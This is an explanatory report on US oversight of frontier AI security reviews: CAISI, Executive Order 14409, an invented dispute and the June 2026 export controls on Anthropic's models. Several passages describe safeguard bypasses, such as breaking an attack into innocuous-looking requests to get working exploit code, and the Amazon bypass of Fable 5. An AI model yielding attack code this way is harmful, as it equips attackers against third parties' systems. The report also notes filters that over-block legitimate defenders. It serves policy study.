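# Dispute resolution and legal authority for requiring AI developers to change models after a security review

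## Reviews, findings and the power to require a change

A security review of an AI model tests what the model could help a malicious user do, such as break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and how well its safeguards hold when users try to get past them. Governments now run such reviews on the most capable models, often before public release. In the United States, the main civilian reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

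A review can produce a finding, which is a reviewer's conclusion that a model has a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard. The reviewer may then ask for a mitigation, which is any change that reduces the risk. A mitigation can change the model, its safeguards, who may use it, or when it is released. The developer, the company that trains the model and controls its release, decides whether to make the change.

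Developers and government reviewers often want the same thing. The UK's AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of CAISI, says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it works with companies both to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. OpenAI reported that it fixed one set of flaws within a business day of learning about them from CAISI, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with security improvements at both companies. The harder cases are those in which the developer thinks the reviewers are wrong, or accepts their findings but releases the model anyway. Whether anyone can then make the company change the model depends on the government's legal powers.

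### Who reviews models in the United States

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 29 August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and it planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). These memoranda of understanding were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

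The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and continued the testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted the five as every major American frontier lab, though neither announcement names Meta.

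CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements".

Cooperation with CAISI is voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody at the frontier companies, or elsewhere in the federal government, has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that no statute sets out its responsibilities. Its funding this year is about $15 million. The British institute has almost six times as much but also lacks direct regulatory powers, so CAISI's lack of money and lack of authority are separate problems. Outsiders can also see little of the process. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements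 from its website in May without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. If a developer rejected a finding, the public might therefore never learn what it was.

The National Security Agency now has a role alongside CAISI, which was previously the only federal body involved. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities meet a classified threshold.

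### An invented dispute

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The model helps programmers find security holes in their own software, and its safeguards should make it refuse to write working attacks on anyone else's. Government reviewers test it for ten days and report that a user who splits an attack into a dozen harmless-looking requests gets working attack code in 30 of 100 attempts. They ask that, before release, the developer add a filter that reads the whole conversation instead of one message at a time.

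The developer disagrees. Its engineers can reproduce the bypass, but only against old software with publicly known holes that free attack tools already exploit. They also think the filter would block hospital security staff and other defenders who have good reasons to ask such questions.

The parties in this example do not dispute that the bypass works, but they disagree about how much it matters and whether this remedy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. More testing, such as trying the bypass on current software, could narrow the disagreement, but someone would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable.

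In real reviews, developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure the model's underlying capabilities. A finding from such a version concerns capability, and the developer can fairly answer that customers will never get that version. The dispute is then about whether the safeguards on the released version are strong enough. In the invented case, the reviewers tested the model with its safeguards on, so the developer cannot give that answer.

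### Four separate powers

The government's options in the disagreement depend on which of four powers it has. People who talk about "regulating" or "vetting" models often don't distinguish these powers, but a law may grant any one of them without the others.

| Power | What the government could do in the invented dispute | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| To see the model | Demand access to the model and to the developer's own test results | Release the model unchanged |
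| To stop its release | Forbid the launch, or order the developer to withdraw the model afterwards | Pick its own remedy, or keep the model in-house |
| To require a specific fix | Order the developer to add the conversation-wide filter | Release the model once the filter is in place |
| To punish refusal | Fine the developer, or take away something it values | Accept the penalty and carry on, if no order forbids it |

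The power to get information about a model is the easiest to find in existing law. In 2023 President Biden, in Executive Order 14110, told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most capable models to report, among other things, how those models had performed in red-teaming (simulated attacks and misuse). Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, traced this requirement to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The reporting duty did not oblige developers to act on a worrying test result. (President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.) A draft bill in Congress has a similar gap. Transformer reports that it would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to carry out the auditor's recommendations.

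To stop a release, the government needs the authority to issue a halting order, which is a binding order to stop releasing, running or offering a model. The order need not identify what is wrong with the model or how to fix it. It still gives officials considerable leverage, because a developer losing revenue every day may agree to a filter that no statute would have let the government impose. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic is the main example of the government using a power over access on a frontier model.

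Requiring a specific fix puts a greater burden on the government, because officials have to know which fix works, and they share the blame if it fails. This power already exists in other fields. In *Sackett v. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, a 2012 Supreme Court case, the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered a couple to restore their land according to a plan it had approved. The order also required them to let officials onto the property and show them the records. The agency could require both the restoration and the access because it was enforcing a statute on water pollution.

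The government's other powers depend on its power to punish, because without some penalty a developer can treat an order as advice. But the government can also have the power to punish without the power to order a change. An agency with no authority to order the filter might still stop buying the developer's products, and a company with large federal contracts would have to weigh that.

### Why an executive order is not enough

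An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to direct CAISI to test models, or to direct an agency to use powers Congress has already given it. Private companies are not part of the executive branch, so an order can bind them only if the president has a separate source of legal authority.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a few hours before a nationwide steel strike, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government's lawyers admitted that those conditions had not been met. They described the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, as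 too cumbersome for the crisis, and relied instead on an "inherent power" of the presidency. The Court rejected this argument. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found that neither authorised the seizure. Congress had considered allowing seizures to settle labour disputes in 1947 and had voted against it.

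That last point matters in Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which lawyers often cite when they argue about the limits of presidential power. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* summarises the opinion's three categories: a president is strongest when acting with Congress's authority, is in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and is in a third category when acting against Congress's expressed or implied will. Jackson considered the president's position weakest in the third category.

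In the invented dispute, the president could order the developer to add the filter, but unless a statute or constitutional power authorized the order, the developer could refuse and expect to win in court. President Trump invoked no particular statute in Executive Order 14409 and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) likewise argues that if he had tried to create a permit system on that legal basis, the courts would have stopped it at once.

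The question is therefore which statute the government can rely on. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues reviewed the candidates, including the Defense Production Act, export controls and the rules on dangerous pathogens. They concluded that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, though parts of it might support parts of such a system. They also thought export controls were likely to be used further, and two years later that forecast looks sound.

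### How a company contests an agency's decision

If a statute did let an agency order the filter, the developer would first reply to the agency. It could send its own test results, point out that the bypass works only on old software, or propose a cheaper fix. Replying costs little and puts the developer's evidence on file, where a court can later consider it, because courts normally judge an agency's decision on the record the agency had at the time. The developer would next use the agency's internal appeal, if there is one, and then go to federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies act and when courts may review their actions.

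Companies used this route in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), according to FindLaw's text of the case. They disputed the Corps' formal determination that federal water law covered their land, exhausted the remedies inside the agency, and then sued. The trial court dismissed the case because it found that the Corps had not taken "final agency action", which the APA generally requires for judicial review. An appeals court and the Supreme Court both held that the Corps had taken such action.

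The Supreme Court set the test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). As the Congressional Research Service summarizes it, the action must complete the agency's decision-making, which excludes tentative or intermediate steps, and it must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. A draft finding that reviewers send to the developer for comment is tentative, so it isn't final. An order to install the filter by a fixed date meets the test, much as the order to restore the land did in *Sackett*.

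A CAISI finding under a voluntary agreement changes nobody's legal position, even if the reviewers have finished their work and signed the report, so a developer that thinks the finding is mistaken very probably cannot challenge it in court. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticises the test for final agency action because it seems to keep courts from reviewing an agency's non-binding statements until the agency enforces something. A developer therefore has less to challenge when the pressure is informal, even where an official's displeasure could seriously harm the company.

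That could change if Congress attached legal consequences to findings. In *Bennett v. Spear*, the Supreme Court held that wildlife officials' expert opinion on whether a federal project would harm protected species was final agency action because it had legal consequences. By analogy, if a CAISI finding triggered a statutory duty to mitigate, the developer could probably challenge the finding.

Section 706 of the APA requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or that was taken without following a required procedure. Judges ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation. They do not rerun the tests, and on technical matters they usually defer somewhat to the agency's experts. The developer in the example would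 probably lose if it argued only that 30 successes in 100 is too few to worry about. It would have a stronger case if it could show that the agency ignored the developer's results on current software. Its case would be stronger still if it could show that the statute does not cover model safeguards, because since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Even a win may be temporary, as the agency can often issue the order again with better reasons. Congress can also rule out APA review under a particular statute, and has done so for some national security powers.

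A lawsuit does not by itself suspend the order, either. The developer also needs a preliminary injunction, which stops the government from enforcing the order while the case proceeds. The steel companies obtained one on 30 April 1952, but an appeals court suspended it the same day. They won in the Supreme Court on 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure. That is very quick for a case that reaches the Supreme Court, but the developer in the example had planned to release its model in three weeks.

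## Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get its new model, Mythos, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting holes in software. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was largely a response to that announcement. The order lets the government examine such models early if their developers agree. The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to come from elsewhere, such as CAISI's agreements with developers.

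### The terms of section 3

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the procedure. Trump gave three officials 60 days to design it: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure). The commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, is only listed as someone to consult, and the order does not mention CAISI by name.

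The officials had to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA before deciding which models qualify. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could tell a developer that its model qualifies without explaining why.

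The benchmark measures what a model can do, and section 3 contains no test of the model's safeguards. In the hypothetical dispute over the conversation-wide filter, the model might qualify as a covered frontier model because of its skill at writing attack code. The reviewers' finding was about its safeguards, which don't affect the designation. Officials with access to the model might well discover the bypass, but section 3 gives them no procedure for dealing with it.

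The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify as a covered model, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

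Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Public release follows the partners' access period, which has no fixed length. A draft of the order asked for up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Industry representatives argued that such a long review would slow their products down.

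The government has to protect what it receives, under terms that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and leaks by insiders. Developers have good reason to care about those terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target for attackers.

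Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The export-control order that the Commerce Department issued against Anthropic ten days later therefore did not contradict the disclaimer's wording.

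### What is known about the August framework

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details about its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Axios also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* (Semafor) cites people familiar with the plans as saying that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the draft lacked detail or changed considerably afterwards.

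Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration was not obliged to publicize something just because it was unclassified. In Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three unnamed sources said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

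The most specific account of what participants must do is a leak at second hand. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) attributes three details to Axios's unnamed sources:

- Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt from review.
- Models under review sit in secure environments.
- The developer's own staff can make only limited use of a model during the 30 days.

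If the last detail is right, taking part would burden a company whose engineers rely on its newest model. But Blaze Media also describes the framework itself as classified, which seems to conflict with the official's remark to Axios, so its whole account may be unreliable.

The exemption for open-source models would matter a lot if it exists, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies. The better-sourced reports don't settle whether it does. Axios learned only that the White House meetings had covered open-source models and included staff from Nvidia, the chip maker. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

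### A finding's path through the process

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical dispute volunteers its model, and reviewers discover the bypass on day 10. It isn't clear which agency would handle the finding. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the framework. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, which could leave much of the testing with CAISI. Whichever agency holds the finding has a reason to share it with the developer, since nobody else can change the model, but the developer has no right to see it.

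No step in the order calls for a fix to the model. The only remediation it provides for is in section 2, under which the Treasury forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities in other people's software and the distribution of patches. The order reduces risk mainly by letting the government and its trusted partners use the model to find holes in their systems before attackers get access to the model.

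A head start makes sense for newly discovered holes, but it would help less in the hypothetical dispute, where the bypass produces attacks on old software with publicly known holes. Patches for many of those holes probably exist already, but the owners haven't installed them, and another 30 days would not change much for a hospital that is years behind on its updates.

Reviewers can still ask for a change, and officials have done so informally, as when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June. The developer can agree, propose a cheaper alternative, or decline. Section 3 contains no rule for choosing among these responses.

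The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to its partners, so the developer largely controls when the review ends. Reviewers who need longer have to ask. On day 31, the developer may release the model to those partners with the bypass still there. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, pointed out that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends.

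No appeal process is known either. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials ignored the 30-day limit. A developer suing under the Administrative Procedure Act would have trouble showing that the designation of its model as "covered" is a final agency action, because the designation imposes no legal duty on the developer under the order.

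On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration what "appeal or remediation process" developers would have, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and foreign governments towards Chinese ones. No public reply is known. The framework may include an appeal process that has been disclosed only to the participating companies.

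For now, a developer's simplest way to contest a finding is to stop taking part. The executive order sets no penalty for withdrawing. But after the export-control order against Anthropic, a company would have to consider what other powers the government might use.

### Fixes that followed CAISI's findings

The known examples of developers acting on government findings predate the order and come from CAISI's voluntary agreements. In one case, OpenAI fixed within one business day flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. OpenAI said that a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

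The ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence that government testers can find serious problems that a capable company has missed, but it is weak evidence about disputes. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix flaws that let strangers take over its customers' accounts, and it could do so quickly without making the product less useful. The argument for the filter in the hypothetical dispute is much less clear, so a developer with an excellent record of fixing flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent could still refuse the filter.

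The examples also come from the companies and the agency, which both have reasons to publicise successes. They would be much less likely to announce that a developer had turned down a request.

### Whether the review should have fixed rules

De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that the government can reasonably review frontier models before release and that some technical details should stay secret, but she objects that officials have too much discretion. She wants developers, customers and members of Congress to be able to find out what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision and what the public will learn.

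Her answer to the second of these is a maximum period and a short list of permitted outcomes. Reviewers would have to choose one:

- let the release proceed
- let it proceed with conditions
- limit who can use the model
- delay it for a set time to gather more evidence
- restrict it under a named legal authority

Under De Mooy's proposal, reviewers would have to give written reasons tied to published standards. If they reached no decision in time, the developer could release the model. A developer that disagreed with a decision would get an explanation of the evidence, with only narrow redactions for national security, and a stated way to get a restriction lifted. It could also appeal to a different government authority, which De Mooy does not name.

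In the invented dispute, this would require both parties to be specific. If the reviewers chose "proceed with conditions", they would have to explain why 30 successes in 100 attempts justify the filter. The developer could argue on appeal that the attacks work only on old software, and someone other than the original reviewers would decide whether that matters.

Release by default would change little legally, since under a voluntary order developers can release on day 31 anyway. In practice, it would limit informal pressure, because officials could no longer keep a company waiting without either deciding or naming a law that lets them restrict the model. However, a developer could hand over the model late, or withhold its own test results, and let the time run out. Starting the review period only when the reviewers have everything they need would mostly prevent this.

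De Mooy's scheme still gives reviewers no new power to require the filter. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to act. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he suggests that presidents may need a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

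A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) made the best-developed argument for keeping review voluntary. In *Kicking the Tires*, they doubted that the president had the authority to require vetting, but thought he could achieve the main goal without a mandate. Under their proposal, developers would give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI concluded that the model threatened critical infrastructure, it would tell CISA, whose director could draw on a federal Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help governments and companies find and fix their vulnerabilities.

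They expected developers to agree out of self-interest. In their example, a model with strong cyber skills comes out days before an election, and politicians then blame it for supposed attacks on voting systems. A company that had skipped federal testing would be in a very bad position. Taking part might also help developers prevent mandatory rules.

Ball and Frazier's plan contains no request to change the model. That may be an advantage in the hypothetical dispute, because money from the fund could help hospitals repair the old software that the attacks depend on, and legitimate users would not have to put up with the filter. The legal trigger is a difficulty, though, because the CISA director must first find that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier argue that the wide release of a powerful model would probably count as a significant incident.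 It is less clear that a general rise in the risk of attacks is specific or imminent enough.

Their proposal also offers little support for the secrecy that followed, since it assumed that CAISI would use publicly disclosed tests. One reason to keep some tests secret is that a published benchmark could show attackers which capabilities to look for. Another is that a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy replies that export-control rules have long set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

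The comparison works better for encryption than for AI. Anyone can check the length of an encryption key, but no single number captures a model's ability to break into computers. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training, but De Mooy concedes that developers can stay under a computation limit or add dangerous skills later with very little computation. Published criteria for AI would have to rely partly on descriptions of capabilities, and officials would keep some discretion in applying them.

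That is a reason to keep particular tests secret, but a poor reason to hide the whole procedure, because attackers learn nothing useful from knowing how long a review lasts or who hears an appeal. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies the White House had invited. Smaller developers have the most to lose from this secrecy, because they may have to decide whether to volunteer a model before seeing the terms.

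### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it created no new regulatory requirements. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It relies on oversight inside the companies and on outside auditors instead of government reviewers.

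Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", in the words quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves.

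The dates came later. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal AI policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force, presumably the same body, met the companies. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date.

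If managers ignore the auditor, the matter goes to the board committee, which the accord makes responsible for seeing that they fix the problem. This is a meaningful check because a board can overrule or replace a chief executive, while CAISI can only make requests. If the board sides with the managers, the process ends. None of the four layers includes a fine, a halting order or a requirement that the auditor inform the government or the public. Each company also hires its own auditor, so it may be able to choose a more agreeable one next time.

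The auditor's task is also narrower than a security review. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. In the invented dispute, an auditor might report the bypass as a failure, because the safeguards should make the model refuse to write attacks on other people's software. The developer could answer that it had designed the filter to read one message at a time and that the filter was working as designed.

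A company that ignored its auditor could still suffer for it. The auditor might resign, or the disagreement might leak and worry customers. If the company had publicly claimed to follow its auditor's advice, the Federal Trade Commission could ask whether the claim was deceptive. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But a law that only copied the four layers would still leave the final decision to the company's board.

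## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that look for security flaws in their own software. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted both models, and Anthropic shut them down for every customer.

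American and British government testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic said the US government had explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). If officials did approve it, their approval had no legal force and did not protect the company when they changed their minds.

### The bypass and the calls of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

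The next day Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports conflicting accounts from the two sides. Administration officials said they had urged Anthropic for hours to withdraw Fable voluntarily and work with them on the vulnerabilities. They said Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. A person close to Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and never described the threat.

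Herrera and Nolan reported that officials demanded Anthropic either fix the bypass or remove the models. These accounts all agree that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and only later used legal power. If the 90-minute deadline was real, though, fixing the bypass was hardly a realistic option, because the eventual fix took about two weeks of work with the government.

### The licence requirement

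Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It was an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. These letters normally come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items.

According to the text in News Times (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence, until further notice, before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located. The requirement covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer on a work visa use either model in its offices.

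Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 over emerging technologies, and a BIS rule on military-intelligence uses. Export-control specialists doubted that either ground covered customers who use a model remotely.

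The letter restricted foreign access and allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. But it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the order would force a full shutdown. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

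### Anthropic's answer and the government's reasons

Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but denied that it mattered much. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that new releases across the industry would essentially stop if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass.

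Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tried, including several of its own older ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, attackers who could use those models lost nothing when Fable was withdrawn. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter. The comparison still rests on Anthropic's own tests. A US official told Axios that the government had run tests too, but no results from them are known to be public.

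Government officials gave different reasons. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), one said that the company had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough, a complaint more about its conduct than about the model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks, which is a condition that no change to Fable could have met.

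Officials were also worried about China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Weeks earlier, officials had considered export controls because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company. According to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, they held off when Anthropic cut the company's access. The government got that mitigation without sending a letter.

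Each of these concerns calls for a different remedy, whether a better filter, stricter vetting of partners, or more time. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the clearest public statement of what would end the controls. In a post that Politico quoted, he wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue, after which the controls would end and Fable would return to general release.

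### The negotiations and the return of access

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model.

On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the military-intelligence risk and whether models still on the market had the same capability. They also asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before acting. Other questions covered what criteria would end the restriction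 and who would decide, which Anthropic needed to know from the first day. The four members requested answers by 26 June, but no public reply is known.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Anthropic could supply the model to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Fable 5 stayed offline and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 the same day, at the government's request.

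Lutnick addressed this letter and the next to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. According to Fortune (2026), Brown had met Lutnick during the talks, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Some sources, such as Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, give the duration as 18 days, measured from the order to its withdrawal. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) gives 19 days, measured to the return of Fable 5. The licence requirement ended sooner for approved Mythos partners, after 14 days.

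Some organisations that Anthropic wanted to have Mythos 5 still lacked access after the order was fully lifted. The company said it had restored access for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the legal requirement ended.

### What Anthropic changed

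The only technical change Anthropic has described is to Fable 5's safeguards, and it reported no change to the underlying model. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and the blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, a problem similar to the one the developer in the invented dispute feared its filter would cause.

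Anthropic never conceded that the finding was serious. It continued to describe the behaviour as routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards blocked only because the company had set them to err on the side of caution. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the order, and the new ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published that opinion.

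The company's other concessions were promises about future releases. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators. It will tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and supply computing power for government research. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments that Lutnick recorded in his letter of 30 June:

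- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

None of the published commitments sets a waiting period or lets officials veto a release. The law firm points out that the specific terms remain undisclosed, so they may go further. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, but officials have published no test for deciding whether Anthropic has broken a commitment.

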